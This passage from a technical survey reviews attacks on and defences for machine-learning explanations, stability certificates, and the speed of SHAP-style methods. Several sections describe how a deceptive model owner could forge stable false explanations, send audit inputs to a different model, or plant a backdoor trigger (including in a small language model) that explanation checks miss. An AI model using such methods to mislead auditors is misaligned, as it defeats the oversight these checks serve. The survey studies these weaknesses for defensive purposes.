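A standard ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so $H$ would have about 23 billion entries. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore approximated its size in later work. Joo and colleagues used a penalty that depends only on the angle between the gradients at nearby inputs. They ignored the gradients' lengths because doubling every entry of a gradient changes it a lot, but the heatmap looks the same once it is rescaled for display.

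*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* compares several such methods on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. Chen and colleagues' method changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by between −1.9 and +2.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training. A cruder penalty, on the size of the gradient itself, had less predictable effects, lowering accuracy by at most about 4 points on six of the sets but by 17 points at one camera location and 33 at another.

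The paper's own method, EGAT, adds three terms to the usual loss. The two that concern explanations most directly are

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \lambda_4\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|, \qquad L_{\text{guide}} = \text{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is a copy of the picture altered to cause a wrong answer, and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap. KL measures how far the class probabilities have moved, and BCE measures how much the heatmap differs from a guide map $M$, which marks the parts of the picture that should matter. The remaining term imposes similar requirements on blends of two pictures. Training takes about 16% longer.

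| Photographs | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, EGAT | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 76.2% | 78.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% |
| Camera location 46 | 79.1% | 78.7% | 3.6% | 42.4% |
| Camera location 100 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 55.3% |

These are large gains for a small change in ordinary accuracy, but the attacks were designed to change the label, not the explanation. The only evidence that EGAT stabilises explanations under attack is heatmaps for three photographs, in which the highlighted area stayed on the dog. The guide map also contributed little to the gains. Without it, accuracy under attack was about the same on most of the eight sets and 7 points higher at camera location 100.

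The choice of guide map is also questionable. EGAT uses a greyscale version of the photograph to avoid paying people to mark the important regions. Training therefore pushes the heatmap towards the bright parts of the picture, so a white wall would count for more than the black dog in front of it. Baniecki and Biecek's survey covers defences meant to protect the explanation. Other defences use explanations to protect the predictions, such as the LIME-based training method in *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026).

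### Models with built-in explanations

Another option is to replace post-hoc methods with a model that produces its explanation as part of its decision. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents one, called XSEC, for tasks such as detecting phishing sites and malicious PDF files.

During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns of malicious or harmless cases. Each prototype has a mask that selects a few features, such as the numbers of links and images on a web page. To classify a new page, XSEC applies every mask, encodes the selected features with a neural network and measures how similar the result is to the mask's prototype. A final layer turns these similarities into a decision. If $s_i$ is the similarity to prototype $i$ and $m_i$ is its mask, the explanation is

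$$w = \sum_{i\in I} s_i\, m_i$$

where $I$ contains the few best-matching prototypes of the predicted class. A feature ranks high if it belongs to the masks of prototypes that the page closely resembles.

XSEC was 93.9% to 99.9% accurate on five tasks, within about 2.6 percentage points of the best ordinary network on each. But on the phishing task it wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate sites, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary convolutional network, so it would more than double the false alarms.

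Shreekumar and colleagues also adapted Dombrowski and colleagues' attack to change XSEC's explanations of phishing sites without changing the label. The label stayed the same in 99.6% of cases. The cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. XSEC has a structural advantage because its masks are fixed after training, so an attacker who keeps the label can change only which of the ten masks appear in the explanation and how much each one counts.

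However, this comparison makes LIME look worse than it is. Even without an attack, two LIME runs on the same phishing site shared only 56% of their top ten features, so some of the drop to 0.131 would have happened anyway. A method that always gives the same explanation for the same input, such as integrated gradients, would have made the comparison fairer.

A built-in explanation can also be incomplete. XSEC's final layer uses the similarities to all the prototypes, but the explanation includes only the best matches and omits how much weight the final layer gives each one. A prototype could therefore influence the decision without appearing in the explanation. The masks show which features went into the encoder, but because the encoder is an ordinary neural network, they don't show what it did with those features.

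### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that works against an existing attack may fail against one designed to get round it. Researchers have tested three of the defences against an attacker who knew about the defence and targeted the defended explanation.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on smoothed explanations. The forged maps were further from their targets than without smoothing, and the changes to the pictures were as large or larger. SmoothGrad did about as well as β-smoothing. But for five of the six explanation methods, the attack on the β-smoothed version ran for fewer steps than the attack on the original (500 instead of 1,500 for the plain gradient), so some of the apparent robustness may come from a weaker attack. The settings were the same only for LRP, and smoothing helped there too.

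Anders and colleagues retrained a network to forge the projected explanation. On pictures of clothes, the result resembled the target much less than when they forged ordinary explanations. This is to be expected, because an attacker can only change the slope along the manifold by changing the network's answers on real pictures, which an accuracy test could reveal. The attacker's best option is probably to exploit an error in the estimated manifold, since the slope can still be changed in any direction that the estimate wrongly includes. Rieger and Hansen tested attacks on the average of several heatmaps, and in their examples the average stayed closer to the original than the single methods did.

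All three tests come from the researchers who proposed the defence, so they are weaker evidence than an outsider's failed attempt to break it would be.

The other defences have faced easier tests. Chauhan and colleagues reused detectors built against LIME and SHAP separately, and they say a fair test would need one built against SHLIME. Shreekumar and colleagues say their attack on XSEC does not establish its robustness to adaptive attacks. Carmichael and Scheirer used Slack and colleagues' original harmless models, which often contradict the decisions on similar real people, and their check detects that contradiction. An attacker who expected the check could choose a harmless model that usually agrees with the biased one, for example by using a defendant's neighbourhood in place of race. Fewer answers would then contradict those decisions, and the explanation would name the neighbourhood.

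### When the owner is the attacker

Robust training is a sensible precaution for a hospital worried about outsiders tampering with its scans. It doesn't protect a regulator from a deceptive bank, because the bank does the training. The same tools can even make a deception harder to disrupt. EGAT's guide term pulls explanations towards a target, as Anders and colleagues' forgery did, and the two differ only in the choice of target. A bank could choose a target in which gender has no importance and add the stability term, so that its explanations would be false and would hardly change when an auditor varied the input.

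Against such an owner, the useful defences are those that an auditor can apply alone, and they differ in the access they require.

| Defence | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| β-smoothing, SmoothGrad, averaged heatmaps | The network's weights |
| Tangent-space projection | The network's weights and many real records |
| On-manifold sampling, Carmichael and Scheirer's check | Answers to queries and many real records |
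| SHLIME | Answers to queries and some background records |
| Robust training, XSEC | Control over the training |

The real records are a weak point if the bank supplies them, because a company can pick a misleading sample, as Laberge and colleagues showed. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor collects the records independently. Credit files are confidential, so a regulator would probably need legal powers to collect them.

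Some attacks have hardly any defences. Baniecki and Biecek matched defences with attacks in 2023 and found no defences that clearly addressed backdoors or data poisoning. An auditor who only examines explanations of a backdoored network's decisions on ordinary images will never see what the network does when the trigger is present, however well the explanation method works.

An auditor with enough data and computing power could also train comparison networks. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Schneider and colleagues tried to detect manipulated Grad-CAM maps this way. They trained 35 networks and checked whether a suspect network's explanations were as good a guide to its predictions as the 35 networks' explanations were to theirs. They concluded that detection is difficult without expert knowledge of the subject.

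## Can the stability of an explanation be guaranteed?

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an explanation keeps some property under every change of a defined kind, though some certificates hold only with a stated probability. It rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones that nobody has tried. Anyone relying on a certificate has to know which property and which changes it covers, and which model it applies to, because some certificates hold only for a modified version of the model.

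The simplest guarantee relies on the gradient of a ReLU network being constant within each linear region, so no change to the input smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary can alter the gradient. If a bank scores applicants by the lower of two marks, the boundary lies where the marks are equal. An applicant with marks of 1 and 3 is 1.41 away from it, but one with marks of 1.00 and 1.01 is only 0.007 away. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this guarantee covers the gradient but not every explanation method.

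### One word for several guarantees

Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same words for different kinds of robustness, so they arranged the definitions in a hierarchy. Depending on the definition, two explanations must be identical, differ by at most a fixed amount, or differ by at most $K$ times the distance between their inputs (the Lipschitz condition). This requirement may apply to all pairs of inputs, only pairs within a distance $\delta$ of each other, only pairs with the same predicted class, or only pairs that meet both conditions.

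This gives twelve definitions, and the stricter ones imply the looser ones. For example, under a Lipschitz condition with $K = 2$, explanations of inputs up to 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2. The reverse is not true, because an explanation that changes by 0.2 between two almost identical inputs stays within a fixed limit of 0.2 but breaks the Lipschitz condition. Noppel and Wressnegger consider three of the twelve too strict to be useful, including one that requires the same explanation for every input.

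The term "attributional robustness" is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use it for the Lipschitz condition, while Ivankay and colleagues use it for a fixed limit on how much the explanation can change across nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A guarantee may also hold only around one input. If a bank certifies one applicant's explanation in this way, the certificate does not cover the next applicant's.

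The right definition of stability depends on what the attacker wants. Comparing only inputs with the same predicted class is enough against an attacker who wants to change the explanation and keep the decision, but not against one who wants to change both. A guarantee of stable explanations helps a third attacker, who wants to change the decision while the explanation stays normal. A defender could require the explanation to change whenever the predicted class does, but that would help an attacker who wants to change both.

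### Keeping the top pixels on top

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee how many of a heatmap's $K$ most important pixels stay in the top $K$ under attack. They build on SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies, which has no guarantee of its own. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, let the attacker move the picture by a distance of at most $\rho$, and let every map's scores lie between 0 and 1. If $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest average score, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ whenever

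$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(s_{(i)}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_{(2K-i)}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its inverse converts the scores to a scale on which the attacker can move each by at most $\rho/\sigma$. The formula doubles this because one pixel's score may fall while another's rises. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a pixel scoring 0.90 is guaranteed to stay ahead of any pixel scoring 0.83 or less.

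The rank $2K-i$ comes from a counting argument. Suppose $K$ is 10 and the condition holds for $i = 8$, so the top eight pixels are safely ahead of the 12th and everything below it. If an attack left only seven of the original top ten in place, three new pixels would have joined them, at least one of which must have originally ranked 13th or lower. But the original top eight still rank above that pixel, so all eight must also be in the top ten, which contradicts the assumption that only seven remained.

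In practice, a program can average only a finite number of copies $q$, so the certificate has to allow for an error of $c$ in each score:

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the picture and $p$ is the probability that every estimate is within $c$ of the truth. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. With $p = 0.95$ and SmoothGrad's recommended 50 copies, $c$ is 0.395, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead, which cut $c$ to 0.031 but took about 160 times as much computation.

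Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad got no useful certificate. They therefore simplified each copy's map, giving the most important pixels (the top tenth, for instance) a score of one and the rest zero. A pixel's average score is then the share of copies in which it made the top group. This produced usable certificates on ImageNet, but only for very small alterations, with a distance $\rho$ of 0.03 for the whole picture when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about a fiftieth of one brightness step per value on the usual 0–255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks changed heatmaps significantly with shifts of up to two steps per value, and shifting every value by two steps moves the picture about 100 times as far as the certificate covers.

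*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) offers a stricter guarantee for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, by certifying that all of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$. The certificate covers larger alterations when the gap in importance around rank $k$ is wide, or when the guarantee is loosened to let pixels fall a few places below rank $k$. Attacks show how much the certificate could still improve, because no valid certificate can cover an alteration that changes the top $k$.

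### Adding features without changing the decision

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) define stability differently in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. Their explanation is a set of features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest SHAP values. It is stable if the model makes the same prediction from those features alone as it does when any others are added. In one example, a network recognised a goldfish from the top quarter of the patches but predicted "axolotl" when given one more patch, even though no pixels in the image had been altered.

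Checking every possible addition is impractical. If an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ ways to add others, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore build a smoothed model for which they can calculate a guarantee. It makes copies of the input, keeps each feature in a share $\lambda$ of them and blanks it in the rest, and averages the original model's class probabilities over the copies. An added feature appears in only a share $\lambda$ of the copies, so it can change any class probability by at most $\lambda$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes, nobody can change the prediction by adding up to

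$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

features. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 and $\lambda = 1/4$, $r$ is 1.4, which guarantees one extra feature. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and the same probabilities it would be 2.8, which guarantees two. Because the blanking follows a fixed set of patterns (64 were enough in their tests), the program can compute the average exactly, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

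A stronger guarantee requires a smaller $\lambda$, which makes the model less accurate. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so $\lambda$ must be 1/2 or less to guarantee even one feature. When $\lambda$ is 1/4, each copy hides three-quarters of the picture on average, and the guarantee can never exceed two features. Accuracy fell more for the convolutional network ResNet50 than for transformers as $\lambda$ decreased. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so a bank that wanted the guarantee would have to make its decisions with that less accurate model.

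Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this by measuring how often additions change the prediction instead of requiring that they never do. Let $\alpha$ be a list of ones and zeros marking the selected features, and $x \odot \alpha$ the input with all other features blanked. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contain every selection that includes the original features and at most $r$ more. The soft stability of the explanation is its stability rate,

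$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x\odot\alpha') \cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big]$$

where $\cong$ means that the predicted class is the same and $\alpha'$ is equally likely to be any selection in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$. A rate of 1 is the older, "hard" kind of stability.

The algorithm estimates this rate by sampling:

1. Draw the number of features to add, from 0 to $r$, giving each number a weight equal to how many selections add that many.
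2. Pick that many unselected features at random.
3. Run the model on the enlarged selection and record whether the class stays the same.
4. Repeat $N$ times and report the share of runs in which it did.

Each picture had 196 patches, and the explanation selected 49 of them. With $r = 2$, there is one way to add no patches, 147 ways to add one and 10,731 ways to add two, so nearly 99% of the draws add two.

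Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of runs. The chance that the estimate misses the true rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ this is $\ln 20 / 0.02$, or 149.8, so 150 runs are enough whatever the number of features. If the class stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94, and the true rate is at least 0.84 with 90% confidence. Narrowing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 14,979 runs.

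Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate of hard stability that needs only 22 runs at the same settings, provided the class doesn't change in any of them. The name is misleading, because the certificate shows only, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of the selections change the prediction. In the example with 10,879 selections, that could be more than 1,000. Someone trying to discredit the explanation would search for one of those instead of drawing at random. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough when the stakes are high.

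The method needs no smoothing, so it can certify explanations of the model actually in use. On image models, LIME and SHAP were more stable than the gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than randomly chosen patches. On a language model, the methods had similar stability. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the rate by $\lambda$, so smoothing with $\lambda = 1/2$ raises a bound of 0.80 to 0.90.

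The results depend on how the tester blanks the features, and pictures with most of their patches missing do not resemble real inputs. A dishonest developer could therefore use a detector like Slack and colleagues' to send the blanked inputs to a different model. The certificate would then apply to that model instead of the one making the real decisions.

### Certifying predictions is not enough

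A network can resist attacks on its predictions and still have fragile explanations. Levine and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits correctly under attack, then attacked its heatmaps. On average, 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter by importance stayed there, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training against attacks on the heatmaps raised that share above 80%, though without a proven guarantee.

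Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of this point. Suppose a bank's records include a column that is zero for everyone in the test data. Two models are identical except that one ignores this column and the other gives it a large weight. They must match on accuracy, confidence and every other statistic based on their test results. However, their gradients differ, and so do their decisions once the column stops being zero. In a demonstration on synthetic data, the accuracy of the model with the hidden weight fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when the column became nonzero.

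They conclude that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure in advance without access to its internals. This is true for an auditor who only has results on ordinary records. An auditor who can submit made-up records could set the column to 1 and see the decisions change, but only if they thought to test that column.

Shakhovska and colleagues propose checking predictions and explanations together. They use the term "competence envelope" for the range of conditions in which both checks pass. For predictions, they check conformal coverage. The model gives a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and coverage is how often the set includes it. For explanations, they measure how far the model's overall attributions have drifted from a reference profile, and set the limit on that drift at 0.20.

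One test used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and a simple model that predicts which messages people will forward most. Checking coverage and checking explanation drift revealed different problems. Between January and May, coverage fell from 0.93 to 0.82 as the news changed, while the explanations hardly drifted. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised the drift from 0.13 to 0.33, but coverage was still 0.91.

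In the poisoning experiment, an attacker plants a rare cue in some of the heavily forwarded training messages, so the model learns to associate the cue with popularity. The attacker then adds the cue to other messages. As the poisoned share of the heavily forwarded messages rose from zero to 80%, the model went from wrongly predicting that 28% of the attacker's messages would be popular to wrongly predicting it for 88%. Coverage stayed at 0.90, and accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the cue made the task easier. Explanation drift closely tracked the attack's success, rising from 0.10 to 0.18, but it stayed under the limit of 0.20, so the proposed certificate would have passed the poisoned model too.

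Neither check detected a similar attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The trigger phrase worked 99% of the time once a fifth of one class was poisoned, but coverage stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. The explanation check missed the trigger because it used only clean texts, where the phrase never appeared. The same problem can occur even in a tiny model. If the score includes the term $W \cdot \text{ReLU}(v - 0.5)$ and $v$ is zero in every clean record, the term and its slope are both zero on those records, but setting $v$ to 1 adds $W/2$ to the score.

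The explanation check also needs a trustworthy reference profile, which a regulator will often lack.

### A stable explanation can be wrong

The easiest way to get a perfect stability certificate is to give an explanation that never changes. Xue and colleagues note that an explanation selecting every feature is always stable by their definition, because there are no features left to add. But selecting every feature also makes the explanation useless, because it doesn't distinguish the features that mattered from the rest.

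A false explanation can also be perfectly stable. The altered loan model that Anders and colleagues built is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every applicant, real or imaginary. This constant gradient satisfies even the strictest definition in Noppel and Wressnegger's hierarchy, yet it does not show that gender decides every loan. Certificates of this kind cover only limited changes to the input of a fixed model, so they do not protect against a bank that builds a deceptive model.

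Levine and colleagues' theorem applies to any explanation method whose scores lie between 0 and 1, including a rescaled version of guided backpropagation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a version of the random-weights test, randomising the network layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. The gradient and Grad-CAM responded to these changes, but guided backpropagation did not, so a certificate of its stability would be of little use.

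These randomisation tests require an explanation to change when the model does, while stability requires it to stay nearly the same when the input barely changes. A faithful method should normally pass the tests, but passing doesn't prove that it is faithful. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and drew a map from the results would also pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing may not prove a method unfaithful either, because some of the original results may reflect the chosen tasks more than the explanation methods.

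Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the attributions sum to the change in output from a baseline, and linear roughly means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their separate attributions. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, then in the worst case, using these attributions to infer how the output would respond to changes near the input is no better than guessing.

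Two models that use only income show the problem. The baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1, in a suitable unit. The first model's score equals income. The second model's score rises twice as fast until income reaches 0.75, then falls just as fast as it rose. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second. The attribution is stable in both models, since it changes by at most twice the change in income. In models that add up a separate score for each feature, linearity extends the problem to every feature.

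The usual reply is that this is a worst case. If the bank guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, the second model is impossible and the attribution becomes informative. The theorems don't cover the gradient, because it is not complete. It distinguishes the two models, with slopes of 1 and −2, but only for small changes. An attribution can also correctly measure something else, which is how much of the difference from the baseline each feature accounts for.

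Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Here one query is enough, because at an income of 1.05 the first model gives a score of 1.05 and the second gives 0.90.

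## How fast can explanations be produced in live systems?

Many of the defences and certificates in the last two sections run a model hundreds or thousands of times. That delay is acceptable for a hospital reviewing last week's scans, but not for a bank that has to explain its decision about a card payment while the customer waits in a shop.

### Counting model evaluations

The time needed to produce an explanation depends mostly on how many times the method evaluates the model. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible set of features, so 20 features require $2^{20}$ evaluations, or 1,048,576. Adding ten more features multiplies that number by about a thousand. Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from perhaps 2,000 sets.

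| Time per evaluation | Exact values, 20 features | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000158 ms | 0.17 seconds | 0.3 ms |
| 1 ms | 17 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 100 ms | 29 hours | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The first row uses a time that *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) reports for an XGBoost model scoring card transactions. The time is so short that it almost certainly comes from scoring many transactions together. The altered copies used to produce an explanation can also be scored in batches, because they don't depend on each other. On a graphics card, 2,000 evaluations can take far less than 2,000 times as long as one.

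Background records, however, make explanations slower. If SHAP uses 150 of them to fill in missing features, it has to run the model 150 times for each set of features. For the 2,000 sampled sets, that is 300,000 evaluations, which take five minutes at 1 ms each.

### Exact values from decision trees

Decision trees allow a shortcut, because reaching a leaf depends only on the features tested along the path to it. The shortcut also needs a fast way to handle missing features. The usual version, path-dependent SHAP, follows both branches when a split tests a missing feature and weights each branch by the share of training records that went that way.

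Suppose a bank has 100 past applicants, of whom 50 had low incomes, 30 had high debts and 10 had both. Its tree splits on income first and debts second, and gives a risk of 1 to people with both problems and 0 to everyone else. For a new applicant with both problems, the tree's average output is 0.1 given neither feature, 0.2 given income alone, 0.5 given debts alone and 1 given both. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for income and 0.6 for debts.

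The same values follow from a formula that never lists the sets of features. For one leaf,

$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i-1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\ne i}\big(1-p+p\,q_j\big)\,dp$$

where $R$ is the leaf's contribution when no feature is known, and $q_i$ is the factor by which knowing feature $i$ multiplies it. The product covers the other features on the path, and $p$ is the chance that each of them is already known. In the example, $R$ is 0.1, and $q$ is 2 for income and 5 for debts. Income therefore gets $0.1 \times 1 \times \int_0^1 (1+4p)\,dp$, which is 0.3.

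*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calculates this integral from the integrand's values at eight fixed points. The result is exact for paths with up to 16 different features, and in the paper's tests the error on longer paths was no larger than ordinary rounding error. The paper also compares how much computation earlier algorithms need. In the table, $M$ is the number of records to explain, $T$ the number of trees, $L$ and $N$ the numbers of leaves and nodes per tree, $D$ the depth, and $d$ the largest number of different features on a path.

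| Algorithm | Work grows with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $MTLD^2$ | Rounding errors in very deep trees |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2, Woodelf | $MTLD$ | Preparation grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | $MTND$ | Numerically unstable |
| TreeGrad-Shap | $MTN\lceil d/2\rceil$ | Slower when paths use many features |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $MTN$ in practice | Not strictly exact beyond 16 features on a path |

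They timed their method against TreeSHAP on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor and against its GPU version on an Nvidia V100. The times below are in seconds for 1,000 records.

| Model | TreeSHAP, CPU | New method, CPU | TreeSHAP, GPU | New method, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 10 trees | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Census incomes, 1,000 trees | 7.84 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| House prices, 1,000 trees | 29.0 | 7.68 | 8.39 | 2.71 |
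| Pictures of clothes, 10,000 trees | 51.8 | 5.64 | 14.1 | 2.43 |

Even the slowest entry comes to 52 ms per record. The new method is already in general use, since XGBoost's *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes list it as the library's new TreeSHAP implementation. The *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* extends its GPU version. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) has since been faster than that version in 17 of 18 combinations of model and batch size on an Nvidia RTX A6000.

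But path-dependent SHAP can explain two equivalent trees differently. If the bank's tree checked debts before income, it would give every applicant the same score as before. However, the average answer with income alone would now be 0.3, and with debts alone 0.33, so income would get 0.43 and debts 0.47, whereas debts got twice as much credit as income in the first tree. If one of the features were gender, a developer could choose the order that made it look less important. Filling in the missing features from the 100 records gives 0.35 and 0.55 for both trees, but takes more computation.

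### Choosing better samples

For other kinds of model, the main alternative is to sample sets of features or random orders in which to add them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this error on an artificial signal. With 128 random orders, the noise in an attribution was about 14% of the size of a typical attribution. Reducing it to 1.4% would take about 12,800 orders.

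Estimators can get more from each evaluation by testing a set of features together with its complement, the set of all the others. For the refused applicant in the first section, the model predicted 0.3 with neither feature, 0.5 with income, 0.4 with debt and 0.8 with both. Income's Shapley value is $\frac{1}{2}[(0.8-0.3)+(0.5-0.4)] = 0.3$. Each difference in this formula compares a set with its complement. Shapley values can be calculated from such differences for any number of features, so a recent estimator called OddSHAP fits a model only to them.

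*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) also uses the results so far to choose the next pair. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome for untested sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then evaluates the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Averaged over 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

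Choosing the pairs takes time too. An earlier method of the same kind spent 18 hours choosing 2,048 evaluations for a model with 101 features, and ShapleyOG cut this to under a minute. OddSHAP still reaches a given accuracy sooner if one evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time if one takes 0.1 seconds or more. At 0.1 seconds each, even 256 evaluations take 26 seconds, so ShapleyOG suits slow models whose explanations aren't needed immediately.

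### Training a network to explain

An amortised explainer does most of the work in advance. It is a network that learns to predict explanations, so that each new one takes a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train one without knowing any true Shapley values. Their explainer $\phi_\theta$ minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y,s}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(s)-v_{x,y}(\mathbf 0)-s^{\top}\phi_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

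Here $x$ is a record, $y$ is a class, and $s$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks a random set of features. The model's output for class $y$ is $v_{x,y}(s)$ when it is given only those features, and $v_{x,y}(\mathbf 0)$ when it is given none. At each training step, the program adds up the explainer's attributions for the features in the set, compares the sum with the change in output, $v_{x,y}(s) - v_{x,y}(\mathbf 0)$, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. Minimizing this difference gives the true Shapley values if large and small sets are weighted correctly, the attributions add up to the correct total, and there is enough data and a flexible enough network.

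An explainer's attributions should add up to the change in the model's output, and a simple correction ensures that they do. If the attributions for three features sum to 0.44 and the output changed by 0.50, the program adds 0.02 to each. Jethani and colleagues prove that this always moves the estimate closer to the true values. On data about news articles, census incomes and bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

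By default, FastSHAP handles missing features with an on-manifold method, so it can credit a feature that the model never uses. Jethani and colleagues also tried the ordinary method on bank-marketing data, and the explainer was accurate there too.

Training saves computation only if the bank needs many explanations of the same model. If training took 10 million evaluations and a sampled explanation took 2,000, training would save computation only after 5,000 explanations, and the bank would have to repeat it whenever it replaced the model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) acknowledges that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model. One way to reduce the computation is to train on noisy estimates that are quick to produce, as *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) does. This can fail when the estimates are too noisy, and it is hard to predict how much computation a given accuracy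 will take.

Once trained, these explainers are very fast. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) generalises FastSHAP so that sets of features of different sizes can have different weights. On an Nvidia GTX 1080, both methods explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for saliency maps, 17.9 for Grad-CAM and 147 for integrated gradients. A saliency map takes only one forward and one backward pass, so part of the sevenfold gap probably comes from how the programs batched the images. With the new weights, FW-Shapley's attributions no longer have to sum to the change in the model's output.

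Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, build the explainer into the model. Their network, ShapPFN, predicts by adding up one number per feature, and an extra training term pushes those numbers towards Shapley values. For 50 records, ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average over 14 datasets, while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds. Kernel SHAP's time ranged from 3.5 seconds on the easiest dataset to 4,016 on the hardest. The two methods agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement), though only on datasets with few features. Without the extra training term, $R^2$ fell to 0.18 even though the numbers still added up exactly to the prediction, so a correct total is poor evidence that an explanation divides the credit correctly.

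### Times from fraud, security and heart monitoring

Shreekumar and colleagues timed their self-explaining model XSEC and several post-hoc methods, one case at a time, on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3050 Ti. The table shows the average time per case, which is their total divided by the roughly 2,000 cases in each test set. It also shows how many of the top ten features stayed the same when they reran a method with a different random seed.

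| Method | Time per phishing site | Time per PDF file | Same top ten, phishing | Same top ten, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.35 ms | 0.37 ms | 100% | 100% |
| XSEC | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 5.3 ms | 5.4 ms | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 9 ms | 97 ms | 56% | 12% |
| SHAP | 21 ms | 201 ms | 77% | 17% |

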